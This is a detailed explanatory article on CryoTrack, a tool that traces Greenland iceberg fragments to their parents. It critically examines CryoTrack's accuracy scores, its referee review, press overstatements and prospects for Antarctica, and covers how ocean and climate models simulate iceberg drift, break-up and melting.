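| Root precision | Share of icebergs traced to the right first iceberg | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Root area precision | The same share, by area | 0.94 | 0.96 |
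| Division precision | Share of CryoTrack's generational links that are right | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Division recall | Share of the operators' generational links that CryoTrack found | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Division F1 | Harmonic mean of division precision and recall | 0.37 | 0.46 |

For the last column, the team removed every outline that touched the fjord and repeated the tracking and scoring. One iceberg drifted back into the fjord before it broke up, so they corrected its identity by hand to check the parentage of its fragments.

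### What a tracking accuracy of 0.98 means

Evans and colleagues report in their results that CryoTrack's tracking accuracy was 0.98, or 98%. The abstract on the journal's website misprints this as "0.98 %".

Even the correct figure looks better than it is. Matula, Maška and colleagues (2015), in *Cell Tracking Accuracy Measurement Based on Comparison of Acyclic Oriented Graphs*, devised this measure for cells. They treated a tracking result as a network of objects and links, and added up the effort of correcting it by hand. Under the weights in traccuracy's *CTC/AOGM Metrics*, adding a missed object costs 10 points, adding a missed link costs 1.5 and deleting a false link costs 1. The score compares the total with the cost of building the whole network from nothing:

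TRA = 1 − C / (10V + 1.5E)

where C is the cost of the corrections, V is the number of outlines in the database and E is the number of links.

CryoTrack could not incur any of the 10-point penalties, because the team had supplied every outline. A program that made no links at all would have avoided them too. Its corrections would cost 1.5E, and since almost every outline has one link to an earlier one, E is nearly the same as V. Its tracking accuracy would be about

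1 − 1.5 / 11.5 = 0.87

A score of 0.98 is therefore about 85% of the way from no tracking to perfect tracking. The team did not publish traccuracy's separate score for the links alone, which would be roughly 0.85 for the full area and 0.92 without the fjord, each give or take about 0.04 because of rounding.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection left the tracking accuracy "artificially elevated". They suggest that this accuracy figure could still be a useful benchmark for later studies that start from automatic detections.

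### Broken tracks and mixed-up tracks

Target effectiveness and track purity show more clearly what went wrong. Suppose the operators followed an iceberg through ten links, and CryoTrack missed one of them, producing two tracks of six and three links. The longer track covers six of the ten links, so the target effectiveness is 60%. Both tracks have a purity of 100% because neither contains any other iceberg. If CryoTrack had instead jumped to a neighbouring iceberg halfway, the purity would have fallen as well.

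In the full area, purity was 0.87 and effectiveness 0.72, so CryoTrack cut tracks short more often than it mixed up icebergs. For many uses this is the less harmful error, because a short track is still correct for the period it covers.

traccuracy's *Track Overlap Metrics* explains that the software starts a new track after every break-up and gives long tracks more weight. Both scores therefore mainly reflect how well CryoTrack follows icebergs while they stay intact.

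Leaving out the fjord raised effectiveness to 0.83 but barely changed purity. False family links probably explain much of this. When CryoTrack wrongly assigns a child to an intact iceberg, it also gives the iceberg a new identity, which splits its track in two.

### How long CryoTrack keeps an iceberg's identity

An iceberg's recent path matters more than its ancestry for avoiding collisions, so the team also measured how often CryoTrack gave an iceberg the right identity after different numbers of time steps. After one time step, precision was 0.97, recall 0.90 and F1 0.93. F1 stayed above 0.90 for up to five time steps and above 0.75 for up to 30.

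The decline is slow. If every iceberg had the same risk of error at every step, a score of 0.93 would fall to about 0.70 after five steps and 0.11 after 30. The errors must be concentrated in certain icebergs, while CryoTrack follows others almost perfectly for a long time. The scores for long intervals are probably also biased towards icebergs that are easy to follow, because an iceberg that breaks up gets a new identity and drops out of the comparison.

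Evans and colleagues describe five intervals as about two months and 30 as about a year. These figures are based on two weeks per interval, which was how often the operators aimed to view any one place. But the 706 time steps in the study average just under three days, so five of them last about two weeks and 30 last about twelve weeks.

"30 intervals" more likely means about three months than a year, and even that is only an average. The longer figures would be right if an interval meant the gap between two views of the same iceberg, but the team's description of the results refers to 30 "time steps". A referee had asked them to show this result in hours or days. Evans and colleagues replied that the steps were irregular and that converting them to physical time made no sense, yet they kept the conversion in the published paper.

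### Half of the icebergs, but 94% of the area

Root precision measures how often CryoTrack traced an iceberg to the right origin. For each iceberg's last observation, the team checked whether CryoTrack had linked it, through all its parents, to the same first iceberg as the operators had. CryoTrack was right for 51% of the icebergs, but these made up 94% of the total area.

The two figures are compatible because CryoTrack is much better at tracing large icebergs. Suppose there are two icebergs of 50 square kilometres and ten of 0.5 square kilometres, and CryoTrack correctly traces both of the large ones but only four of the small ones. It is right for 6 of the 12 icebergs (50%), but for 102 of the 105 square kilometres (97%). In the real test, the icebergs that CryoTrack traced correctly must have been about 15 times as large, on average, as those it got wrong.

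Evans and colleagues also grouped the icebergs into five size classes, each covering a tenfold range of area. CryoTrack traced the vast majority of icebergs in the two largest classes, which start at 10 and 100 square kilometres. The researchers describe its performance as moderate for icebergs between 0.1 and 10 square kilometres, and it was weakest for the smallest. Since it was right for 51% of all icebergs, its overall success rate for those below 10 square kilometres must have been lower.

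Small icebergs are harder to trace because their short edges have fewer distinctive features and because there are so many of them that lookalikes are common. A referee asked how large an iceberg must be for CryoTrack to trace it reliably. In response, the team added the areas of the size classes to the paper but did not give a minimum.

They take the results for large icebergs as a sign that CryoTrack would also do well with Antarctica's named icebergs, most of which they put at around 10,000 square kilometres. That figure is far too high. Even the iceberg that became A-68A covered only 5,800 square kilometres when it calved, and an iceberg needs to cover only about 69 square kilometres to be named. The correction helps their argument, because the smaller named icebergs are in the size range that CryoTrack handled well in Greenland.

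In the 94% figure, the origin is the first iceberg observed, not the glacier, so a researcher still has to find out where that iceberg calved. An iceberg that never breaks up is its own origin, and CryoTrack gets it right as long as it does not lose the iceberg or assign it a false parent. Large icebergs that drifted south out of the test area in one piece would therefore have raised the score without testing how well CryoTrack matches fragments. The team did not publish a separate figure for icebergs that had broken up.

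The score also covers only the area each iceberg still had when it was last in view. It excludes ice that had already melted or broken into pieces too small to outline. Evans and colleagues think the correctly traced share of the volume is probably higher than 94%, which is plausible because larger icebergs also tend to be thicker.

### Matching fragments to parents

The division scores measure CryoTrack's new ability most directly. In the full area, it found 35% of the operators' generational links, and 38% of the links it proposed were right. (Elsewhere in the paper the second figure is 39%, a difference too small to matter.)

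For every 100 generational links the operators recorded, CryoTrack found 35 and proposed another 57 that were wrong. Without the fjord, it found 34 and proposed about 15 wrong ones.

The team scored each link separately, so a correct link to one child counted even if CryoTrack missed the others. A link also counted if it joined the right two outlines but was the wrong kind, for example if CryoTrack continued an iceberg's tracklet where the operators had recorded a break-up.

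This rule helps explain how CryoTrack could miss most of the family links and still trace 94% of the area. In the invented family tree, iceberg 21 broke into pieces of 104 and 15 square kilometres. If CryoTrack had overlooked the small piece and treated the large one as still being iceberg 21, it would have found only one of the two links but traced 104 of the 119 square kilometres, or 87%, to the right origin.

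A wrong parent does not always mean a wrong origin either. If CryoTrack had linked the small piece to iceberg 22 instead of 21, the parent would be wrong but the origin would still be iceberg 20. But a single missed link near the top of a family tree gives every later fragment the wrong origin.

Evans and colleagues consider the matching good for a first attempt. Its quality is hard to judge because there was no earlier program for this task, and they did not compare CryoTrack with a simpler method, such as linking each new iceberg to the nearest larger one that had recently vanished or shrunk. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much CryoTrack's elaborate edge matching contributes.

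### Where the matching goes wrong

CryoTrack often fails when all the surviving fragments are much smaller than their parent iceberg. Each fragment then has only a short stretch of the parent's edge, and most of the parent's outline has no matching fragment.

Using 256 points for every outline makes this worse. Ten neighbouring points cover about 2.1 kilometres of edge on a parent 20 kilometres long and 10 wide, but only about 140 metres on a fragment one kilometre square. CryoTrack compares these two stretches even though one is 15 times as long as the other. The part of the parent's edge that matches the fragment's 140 metres would fit between two neighbouring points on the parent, so a good match between the stretches is likely to be a coincidence.

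CryoTrack requires 96% of a fragment to lie inside the parent iceberg, but this does not filter out these errors, because a small fragment fits almost anywhere inside a large iceberg. In its true position at the edge, the fragment may fail the test, because the margin for small fragments is only a few metres. CryoTrack can therefore reject the right position and accept a wrong one farther inside.

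The other common failure happens near the front of a glacier, where many small icebergs calve at almost the same time but CryoTrack cannot treat the glacier as their source. If a new iceberg fits inside an older iceberg nearby, CryoTrack records it as a fragment of the older one. In the team's worst published example, which comes from this area, CryoTrack identified one child correctly, missed four and added four that did not belong. Similar mistakes occur at the edges of the study area, where icebergs drift in from outside.

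Evans and colleagues propose adding the outline of the glacier front as another possible parent. CryoTrack could then check whether a new iceberg fits the part the glacier has just lost. They could not try this because the Canadian operators had not outlined the front.

The researchers expect adding the glacier front to improve the lineages substantially, since most scores rose when they left out the fjord. False links became less common, with division precision rising from 0.38 to 0.70. But division recall stayed at about a third. CryoTrack therefore misses about two thirds of family links even where there is no glacier nearby, and adding the front would do little to recover them. Leaving out the fjord also removed the most crowded water, so some of the improvement may have come from reduced crowding.

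### What the referees asked

*The Cryosphere* publishes its referees' comments and the authors' replies. Two anonymous referees commented on the paper, on 8 and 11 August 2025. The team replied on 19 August and submitted a revised paper on 21 August, and the journal accepted it on 22 August.

Both referees liked the method and thought the results promising. One called the division scores "pretty low" and pointed out that the first version illustrated only successful matches. In response, Evans and colleagues added examples of failures and the explanation of the two common causes, but the scores stayed the same.

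The other referee wanted the abstract to state that CryoTrack does not detect icebergs, because detection is still difficult and errors in detection affect the tracking. The team added a sentence saying so but did not test CryoTrack with automatic outlines.

Such a test could change the results considerably. The British Antarctic Survey's detector found 78% of whole icebergs in the crowded water near Thwaites Glacier. If it missed icebergs at random, it would find a given iceberg on both of two dates only 61% of the time (0.78 × 0.78). Btrack's six-step buffer could bridge some of the gaps. But if the detector misses a parent iceberg in the last image before it breaks up, CryoTrack has to match the fragments to an older and less accurate outline.

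The same referee asked the team to discuss the limitations of the hand-made lineages. The team added the example of the apparently missing link, but did not estimate how much such errors could affect CryoTrack's scores. Matula and colleagues had dealt with this problem in cell tracking by having three experts track the same cells and taking the majority view. Doing this for even a small sample of the Greenland icebergs would have shown how often people agree about an iceberg's parent, and so how high a score one could reasonably expect from CryoTrack.

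Neither referee objected to the team tuning and testing CryoTrack on the same icebergs, but one asked for more about the uncertainties in matching fragments. The team replied that the effect of these uncertainties would depend on how people used the lineages, so they preferred not to speculate. They hope a later version will attach a probability to each link. CryoTrack does not yet indicate which links are doubtful, although more than half of its family links in the full area were wrong.

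The referee's broadest concern was that the team had tested CryoTrack only around Petermann Glacier. Many Greenland glaciers frequently calve small icebergs rather than large tabular ones, and the referee thought CryoTrack might struggle with the small ones. The team agreed, and narrowed their claim about tracing ice to its source so that it covered only glaciers that calve large icebergs. They added that small icebergs are unlikely to drift far beyond the fjord, so tracking them matters less for working out where a glacier's fresh water goes. They also thought CryoTrack could work in such fjords, with some adjustment, if radars on land or ships supplied sharper and more frequent images.

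Both sides accepted that tests in other regions were beyond the scope of the paper, because the team knew of no other set of icebergs with recorded lineages. The first referee suggested a database of Antarctic iceberg break-ups that Guan and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. Evans and colleagues added it to the paper as a resource for future tests.

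## The February 2026 announcement and the step to Antarctica

Press reports of the British Antarctic Survey's announcement on 5 February 2026 described a more complete tool than the one in the CryoTrack paper. According to AFP, the Survey's "world-first" AI system automatically identifies and names icebergs when they form, follows them, sometimes for decades, and links the pieces into family trees. Evans said the team had "gone from tracking a few famous icebergs to building full family trees". British scientists told AFP that the system could fill a "major blind spot" in predicting climate change.

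CryoTrack does build family trees, and the team did test it on Greenland icebergs, but several of the other claims go further than the published results.

### Finding and naming icebergs

CryoTrack starts from finished iceberg outlines, so it doesn't find icebergs in satellite images. The instructions for the code, which Evans shares as *CryoTrack* through the account lupinthief, list five steps. The first converts files of outlines into a format that Btrack can read, and none of the others uses an image as input.

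The Survey has a program that finds icebergs, the 2023 detector. Connecting it to CryoTrack would produce something close to the system described in the news reports, but Evans and colleagues left tests with automatic outlines for future work.

CryoTrack assigns each iceberg a whole number, although Oman News Agency's *AI Deployed to Monitor Iceberg Drift and Bolster Maritime Safety* (2026) also reported that the tool names each one. Kubny's term "unique identifiers" was more accurate, but an iceberg gets a new number whenever CryoTrack detects that it has broken up. Unlike the letter in a name such as D-15B, the number does not show where the ice came from.

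"At birth" is inaccurate too. A lineage begins with the first outline of an iceberg, which may date from long after it calved.

The German technology site heise added two misunderstandings. Its article *Climate Research* described a system that regularly analyses new satellite photographs, but Evans's team ran CryoTrack on a finished archive. The article also describes icebergs that "even reassemble", but CryoTrack reassembles only their outlines, on a computer.

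### Decades of drifting and "each fragment"

Some icebergs last for decades, as A-23A did. But the Greenland outlines date from 2008 to 2013, so CryoTrack can't have tracked any iceberg for more than about five and a half years.

Longer journeys would be harder to trace because they usually involve more break-ups. Away from the fjord, CryoTrack found 34% of the links between fragments and their parents. If it had the same chance with every link, it would find both links between a fragment and its grandparent about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34), and all three links to a great-grandparent about 4% of the time. These rates should be higher for large fragments, since CryoTrack traced most large icebergs to the right origin.

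Evans also told reporters that scientists could now see where "each fragment" came from. In the test, CryoTrack traced only 51% of the icebergs to the right origin, although these held 94% of the area. The outlines left out nearly all pieces smaller than 0.1 square kilometres, or about 300 metres across. Many of the "thousands of smaller chunks" in AFP's report would be smaller than that.

### What was new

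Evans and colleagues make a narrower claim than "world-first". They present CryoTrack as the first method they know of that automatically reconstructs lineages when icebergs break up, and as the first scalable tracker to be comprehensively evaluated.

The claim about lineages is well supported, because the earlier trackers were not designed to link fragments to their parents. But the Canadian operators had already made family trees of icebergs by hand, and the team needed them to score CryoTrack. *New AI tool creates iceberg “family tree” from fragmented ice puzzle pieces*, on theweather.net, was therefore wrong to report that CryoTrack's were the first.

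The claim about scalability is less certain. CryoTrack needs no operator once it has the outlines, which removes one obstacle to tracking more icebergs. However, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that larger areas will require a better way of handling time.

AFP contrasted the tool with scientists who pore over satellite images to follow the largest icebergs one by one. This fairly describes how ice services work, but it omits two decades of research on automatic tracking.

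News reports also differed on whether anyone was already using the results. Kubny wrote that the data "are incorporated" into NEMO, a computer model of the ocean. Heise and theweather.net reported only that this was possible, and the paper does not mention this use.

### In what sense CryoTrack is AI

Evans and colleagues call CryoTrack "unsupervised", which means that it works without labelled examples. It does not learn from the operators' links, and it does not use a neural network trained on examples, which is what many readers will take "AI tool" to mean.

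UMAP is the part of CryoTrack that most resembles machine learning. It arranges thousands of outlines on a map by similarity, without labels showing which ones belong to the same iceberg. CryoTrack also estimates the typical drift in each place from the paths it has already found. Btrack uses Bayes' rule, which AI researchers have long used for reasoning with uncertain evidence. The edge matching, by contrast, follows a fixed procedure and doesn't improve with more data.

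CryoTrack therefore counts as AI if the term includes statistical reasoning and learning without labels. (The team also used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, while developing the code.)

Evans and colleagues tried different values for a few settings, such as how much of a fragment must lie inside its parent, and compared the results with the Canadian lineages. The statement in theweather.net's article that the system "was trained on" Greenland icebergs is wrong, because in training a program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output matches a set of examples.

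In an early summary of the project, Evans and colleagues wrote that they "developed" the tracking with the Canadian database. That wording is more accurate, though heise's phrase "initial tests" is also correct.

CryoTrack needs no new training examples for Antarctica, but its settings still come from Greenland. For instance, it uses a standard deviation of 5 kilometres when estimating a fragment's origin, which reflects how ice islands drift around Petermann's fjord and Nares Strait. That value could be much too small or too large in a sea with different currents and a different schedule of images.

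### Why the team expects good results in Antarctica

Evans and colleagues expect CryoTrack to do well with named Antarctic icebergs and with much smaller ones that nobody routinely tracks. They base this mainly on how well it traced large icebergs in Greenland, the biggest of which would have been large enough to be named in Antarctica.

This is convincing for large icebergs that stay in one piece, but less so for their fragments. In Greenland, CryoTrack often failed when fragments were much smaller than their parent, and this problem would be worse with Antarctica's largest icebergs. An iceberg 145 kilometres long and 40 wide would have the same area as the one that became A-68A. Its perimeter would be 370 kilometres, so ten neighbouring points would cover about 13 kilometres of its edge. A square fragment just large enough to be named has sides of 8.3 kilometres, and ten of its points cover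 only 1.2 kilometres. CryoTrack would therefore be comparing a short piece of the fragment's edge with a piece of the parent's edge longer than any side of the fragment.

### Outlines for tens of thousands of icebergs

An Antarctic version would also need automatic outlines. Outlining one giant iceberg by hand can take several minutes, according to the University of Leeds' *AI can map the outline and area of giant icebergs*. Small ones are quicker, but even at one minute each, 40,000 icebergs would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. That would cover the continent only once, and CryoTrack needs new outlines every couple of weeks.

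To produce their map in *Grounded icebergs around Antarctica*, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a neural network called ResUNet to find icebergs in Sentinel-1 radar images. They compared images from different dates to identify the icebergs that had not moved, and used data on water depth and sea ice to remove false alarms. Their method achieved an F1 score above 0.91 and could detect icebergs as small as 0.016 square kilometres, or about 126 metres across. The smallest ice islands in the Greenland test had about six times that area.

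A stationary iceberg may be aground, or it may be floating but stuck in fast ice, which is sea ice attached to the coast. Jiao's team reduced this uncertainty by using images from late February to early April 2025, when there was exceptionally little fast ice. They found 39,619 stationary icebergs with a combined area of 13,430 square kilometres, and were highly confident that 67.4% of them were aground. Fast ice may have been holding the rest.

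The icebergs were spread along 56.5% of the coastline, but 80% of them were along just 14.2% of it. Many were in shallow water or downstream of ice shelves that were breaking up. Jiao's team thinks such clusters may hold fast ice in place like a picket fence. Xinhua's *40,000 grounded icebergs around Antarctica mapped in high resolution* (2026) reported the team's concern that small icebergs could melt and float free as the ocean warms, which might make the fast ice suddenly less stable.

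The F1 score is promising for CryoTrack, since the Survey's own detector scored 0.73 for whole icebergs near Thwaites Glacier. But the two teams used different images, and the new map covers only a few weeks with little fast ice. CryoTrack would need good outlines all year round, and it would need them for moving icebergs too, which Jiao's team deliberately left out. The neural network might be able to outline moving icebergs if researchers dropped the later steps, but they would first have to test it on icebergs drifting among sea ice and in deep water.

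The map also shows why success with large icebergs may not be enough. Icebergs smaller than one square kilometre made up 92.6% of the number and 53.9% of the area. If CryoTrack correctly traced all of the larger icebergs' area but only half of the smaller ones', its score by area would be 46.1 + 27.0 = 73%, compared with 94% in Greenland. Drifting icebergs may have a different mix of sizes, because large ones need deeper water to float.

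Machine-made outlines are also rougher than hand-drawn ones. If a detector's pixels are 40 metres wide, a straight edge running diagonally across the image becomes a staircase with 40-metre steps. CryoTrack could treat these steps as real bumps and notches, especially on small icebergs. Evans and colleagues expect that they will have to adjust how CryoTrack smooths the outlines and the length of edge it compares.

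### Ice shelves as parents

To trace icebergs back to their ice shelves, CryoTrack would need to include the outlines of the shelf fronts as possible parents, as Evans and colleagues proposed for the front of Petermann Glacier. Otherwise someone would have to work out by hand which ice shelf the first iceberg in each lineage came from. The outlines would need updating around the whole continent, which is another task for an automatic detector.

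Tracking icebergs around the whole continent would limit an error that occurred in Greenland, where the tool sometimes assigned false parents to icebergs that had drifted into the study area. Icebergs that follow the Antarctic coast would never leave a study area that surrounded the continent, so the error would occur mainly at the area's northern edge.

### Drift and missing images on a larger scale

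CryoTrack's drift map has 25 × 25 points. A square map covering all the sea south of 60° S would be about 6,700 kilometres wide, so the points would be roughly 270 kilometres apart. CryoTrack starts its search from the point nearest to the fragment, which could be up to 190 kilometres away. For a single time step, it rejects candidate parents more than about 12 kilometres from the estimated origin, so it would often exclude the true parent. The team would need to use a much finer grid or process each region separately.

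Grounded icebergs cause another difficulty. If half of the icebergs in one place are aground while the other half drift 30 kilometres per time step, the map would show a typical drift of about 15 kilometres, which is wrong for both groups by more than CryoTrack allows. A map like the one by Jiao and colleagues might help researchers leave out icebergs known to be stationary when calculating the drift.

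Time steps would become even more of a problem in a study area as large as Antarctica. A satellite might photograph some part of the coast every day, so CryoTrack's limit of six steps would cover less than a week. If satellites returned to a particular iceberg only every two weeks, CryoTrack would start a new lineage for it each time.

The team could raise the limit to 14 steps or more, but that would also let in more wrong candidates. A better solution would be to record which places the satellites covered on each date. CryoTrack could then distinguish an iceberg that has disappeared from one that no satellite has photographed. Evans and colleagues note that other fields have similar problems with incomplete images, and they suggest working together on a general solution.

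### Icebergs with known parents

Researchers also need Antarctic icebergs with known parents to test how well CryoTrack works in Antarctica. Evans and colleagues point to *Fragmentation patterns of Antarctic icebergs in sea ice*, which Guan and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Digital Earth* in 2025. The study combines observations of break-ups with statistical data. It covers icebergs in sea ice, so researchers would need other examples to test CryoTrack on break-ups in the open ocean, such as those of A-68A.

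Researchers need an outline of every fragment and a record of its parent to score CryoTrack as they did in Greenland. The US National Ice Center's announcements could provide a few more cases, such as D-15B and D-15C, which researchers could outline to check whether CryoTrack links them. But these cases would test CryoTrack only on fragments large enough to be named. People would have to reconstruct at least a sample of the smaller fragments' lineages by hand, as the Canadian operators did.

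Evans and colleagues planned to test CryoTrack with automatic outlines and on Antarctic icebergs before using it around the whole continent. The British Antarctic Survey's *Improving how we measure Antarctic sea ice* describes Evans's work there as mainly detecting and tracking icebergs in the Southern Ocean. The team does not appear to have published any Antarctic results from CryoTrack by early December 2026. The Survey's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Lab* page lists the detector as "the first step" towards tracking the complete life cycle of Antarctic icebergs, but gives no results for later steps.

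## Possible uses in climate models and shipping

A climate model simulates its own icebergs as they form, drift and melt. Once Antarctic lineages exist, researchers would use them to check how realistic the simulated icebergs are, rather than feed them directly into the model. Ships' crews want to know where an iceberg will be tomorrow, which CryoTrack does not calculate.

### How an ocean model carries icebergs

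Many older climate models had no icebergs and instead released calved ice at the coast as if it were river water (Martin and Adcroft, 2010). In *NEMO–ICB (v1.0)*, Marsh, Ivchenko and colleagues (2015) used Martin and Adcroft's equations to add drifting icebergs to NEMO (Nucleus for European Modelling of the Ocean). NEMO divides the ocean into cells and calculates the currents, temperature and salinity in each one.

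The UK Earth System Model uses NEMO to simulate the ocean and links it to models of the atmosphere, land, sea ice and marine life. Simulating icebergs better in NEMO could improve the UK's climate projections, but only once modellers adopt the changes in a new version of the Earth System Model.

NEMO-ICB groups its icebergs into size classes, from 40 to 250 metres thick, and moves them as particles that each represent one or more identical icebergs. A particle in the smallest class represents many icebergs, so the model can include a realistic amount of ice without tracking every piece.

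The model works out how each iceberg moves from the forces on it. Stern, Adcroft and Sergienko (2016), in *The effects of Antarctic iceberg calving-size distribution in a global climate model*, write this balance as

M dv/dt = −M f k × v − M g ∇η + F_water + F_air + F_sea ice + F_waves

where M is the iceberg's mass, v is its velocity and dv/dt is its acceleration. The first term on the right is the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation that deflects a moving iceberg to the left in the Southern Hemisphere and to the right in the Northern. Its strength depends on the latitude through f, and k is an arrow pointing straight up. The second term is the pull down the slope of the sea surface, ∇η, with g for gravity. The other terms are the drag of the water, the wind and the sea ice, and the push of the waves.

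The drag of water or wind slows or speeds up the iceberg by

a = −C |v − u| (v − u)

where u is the velocity of the water or air and C depends on the iceberg's size and on what is flowing past it. Doubling the difference in velocity quadruples the drag.

Waves erode the icebergs' sides, warm water melts their bases, and meltwater rising along their submerged walls melts the walls a little further. In the model, wave erosion removed 918 billion tonnes of ice a year in the Southern Ocean, basal melting removed 206 billion, and melting along the walls removed 4 billion.

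Wave erosion thus accounts for 81% of the loss in the model and basal melting for 18%. Tournadre's team estimated that large icebergs lose 80% of their ice by breaking up and 18% by melting from below. These similar estimates describe different things, because the model's waves wear down small icebergs along their own paths, whereas the fragments of a real tabular iceberg can drift thousands of kilometres from their parent. The model's basal share rose to 29% in a test version that used the water temperature at the iceberg's base instead of at the surface.

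Marsh and colleagues simulated the years 1976 to 2005 twice, once with icebergs and once with the same amount of fresh water entering at the coast. With icebergs, the sea surface around much of Antarctica was saltier, and the total mass of Antarctic sea ice was 2.9% lower. But Merino's team had found that iceberg meltwater increased the volume of sea ice. Such results depend heavily on the run used for comparison. When Marsh and colleagues added icebergs without reducing the runoff at the coast, the Southern Ocean became fresher almost everywhere.

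The model reproduced the general pattern of icebergs in the Southern Ocean but did less well in the north-west Atlantic. In the last year of the simulation, 40 icebergs drifted south of 48° N, compared with a real long-term average of about 400. The model also had no giant icebergs.

### Why the size of the icebergs matters

Stern and colleagues tested the effect of size in a climate model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. The model has ten size classes, of which these are four:

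| Length at calving (m) | Area (km²) | Thickness (m) | Icebergs per particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.0026 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 426 | 0.12 | 175 | 20 |
| 1,246 | 1.0 | 250 | 1 |
| 2,285 | 3.5 | 250 | 1 |

They ran the model for 120 years at a time, with every iceberg starting in the same size class, and analysed the last 60 years. The median lifespan was one year for icebergs that began 62 metres long and nine years for those that began 1,659 metres long. The larger icebergs carried more fresh water westwards around the continent. Less of it reached the Amundsen and Bellingshausen Seas, so less sea ice formed there, while more formed along much of the East Antarctic coast.

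Even icebergs in the largest class have only about a twentieth of the minimum area for a named iceberg. A survey by Tournadre's team, cited by Stern and colleagues, found that icebergs larger than 100 square kilometres hold 89% of the total volume. In *A simulation of small to giant Antarctic iceberg evolution*, a model with only small icebergs released more meltwater near the continent and less north of 58° S than one that included giant icebergs.

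If giant icebergs in a climate model can only melt, they survive too long and release fresh water in places where nobody has ever seen an iceberg. *Modeling the breakup of tabular icebergs* (England, Wagner and Eisenman, 2020) describes a scheme in which pieces also break off at random. It imitates the "footloose" process, in which an iceberg's submerged foot causes the edge above it to break off.

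The researchers simulated icebergs of up to 1,000 square kilometres, using reconstructed winds and currents for 1992 to 2019. They set the rate of break-up by comparing the simulated paths and areas with Brigham Young University's iceberg database. With break-up included, the icebergs behaved much more like the real ones, and the pattern of meltwater changed substantially. The better match is partly a result of tuning the scheme to the same database. But the study shows that researchers can use iceberg tracks to improve a model, and could do so before CryoTrack existed.

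### How A-68A came apart

Huth, Adcroft and colleagues (2022), in *Ocean currents break up a tabular iceberg*, studied a different kind of break. In December 2020, A-68A, then 3,900 square kilometres, lost two large pieces near South Georgia. The first broke off around 17 December, probably because the iceberg had touched the seabed. The second, a long "finger" of ice, broke off around 21 December in water much too deep for the iceberg to touch the seabed.

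Huth and colleagues modelled A-68A as roughly 430 particles, spaced about 3 kilometres apart and joined by bonds that snap when pulled too hard. They then simulated 9 to 23 December using observed currents and winds. The model iceberg turned by about 90 degrees, hit the seabed and lost its northern tip. A few days later, the finger drifted into a faster current than the rest of the iceberg and was torn off.

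The model reproduced both breaks with a single set of values, which supports the explanation. But Huth and colleagues had chosen those values to fit this iceberg. They had also moved the shallow area slightly in the model, because the simulated iceberg, driven by ocean-current data, did not drift close enough to the shallow area's real location. They warn that other icebergs may need different values and recommend modelling more icebergs.

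The method is fast enough for climate models. Computing one day of A-68A's life took about 10 seconds, so computing a century with one iceberg of that size would take about four days.

### Icebergs that run aground

Simulated icebergs also have to stop in the right places. On Bear Ridge, an underwater ridge in the Amundsen Sea, grounded icebergs hold back drifting sea ice and so affect how much warm water reaches the nearby ice shelves. In NEMO, icebergs stopped when they touched the ridge but soon floated off again.

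In *Modelled dynamics of floating and grounded icebergs* (2026), Kostov, Holland and colleagues gave the model a more realistic seabed. They measured more than 60 grooves that icebergs had ploughed into Bear Ridge. The grooves averaged 7 metres deep and 189 metres wide. They then covered the model's solid rock seabed with 8 metres of soft sediment. An iceberg that runs aground in the model now has to push the sediment aside, and if it reaches the rock, friction and its own weight also hold it back.

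In a four-year test, the researchers released 14 simulated icebergs, each 395 metres thick, just east of the ridge. Eleven ran aground and stayed for months or years, as real icebergs do, while the other three drifted past to the south. Under the old rules, most rounded the northern end of the ridge within a month. Grounded icebergs are important in the Amundsen Sea because they block sea ice, but the new version does not yet simulate this.

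Icebergs 250 metres thick never touched the ridge. In open water, the Coriolis force balanced almost 80% of the wind's push on the thicker and wider icebergs, so they moved at an average angle of 63 degrees to the wind. The smaller ones followed the wind more closely. A model therefore needs the right size and thickness for each iceberg to predict its direction correctly, even before it melts or breaks.

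### Testing a model with a lineage

Modellers could use CryoTrack's lineages to check whether a model breaks up its icebergs correctly. To test a model against iceberg 20 in the invented family tree, for example, they would place an iceberg of the same area (200 square kilometres) at the same position on the same date, estimate its thickness from altimeter data, and run the model with the winds and currents of the following months.

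The modeller then compares the model with the lineage. The real iceberg broke into pieces of 120 and 78 square kilometres, and the larger piece later broke into pieces of 104 and 15. If the model still had a single iceberg of 190 square kilometres at that point, its ice would be breaking up too slowly. If it had 190 pieces of one square kilometre each, the total area would be about the same, but the ice would melt much sooner and in different places. The modeller needs the sizes and later paths of the fragments to tell these cases apart, and Brigham Young University's database largely lacks them.

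The modeller would need many lineages, because a small error in the current can send a simulated iceberg the wrong way even if the model breaks it up correctly. They would use some lineages to adjust the break-up scheme and others to test it. If the scheme passed, they could put it into a full ocean model to see how the new pattern of meltwater affects currents and sea ice.

For now, CryoTrack's missing and false links would distort such a comparison. Away from Petermann's fjord, it found about 34 of every 100 real links between parents and fragments and added about 15 false ones. A modeller who counted the links would get 49 for every 100 real ones, and might conclude that icebergs produce about half as many fragments as they do. With the fjord included, the count would be about 90, close to the true number only because false links made up for the missing ones. People would have to check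 the lineages first, or CryoTrack would have to indicate how certain each link is.

The dates are also imprecise. A-68A broke twice, four days apart. In images taken every two weeks, the two breaks could look like a single event, and the outlines wouldn't show that the seabed probably caused one and a current the other.

### From an area to a volume of meltwater

An outline gives an iceberg's area, but the volume of meltwater also depends on its thickness and how quickly it melts. In the invented family, the last three icebergs had a combined area of 177 square kilometres. If each thinned by 10 metres but kept the same outline, 1.8 cubic kilometres of ice (about 1.6 billion tonnes) would melt, and CryoTrack would record no change. The 23 square kilometres that had disappeared from the record would have held another 4.1 billion tonnes at a thickness of 200 metres.

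Bouhier's team used altimeters to measure the thickness of two large icebergs, but altimeters pass over small ones less often. Another option is to estimate volume from area. Skourup and colleagues (2026) did this for the icebergs in Upernavik Isfjord in north-west Greenland, according to a summary in *Scientific Outputs*, a page from ACCIBERG, a European project on ice forecasting. They worked out the relation between area and volume from a three-dimensional survey of some of the icebergs, then applied it to 343,769 icebergs in satellite images and got a total of 4.7 cubic kilometres. This was 89% of their best estimate of the ice that the glaciers had supplied, but that estimate ranged from 3.4 to 12.2 cubic kilometres, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

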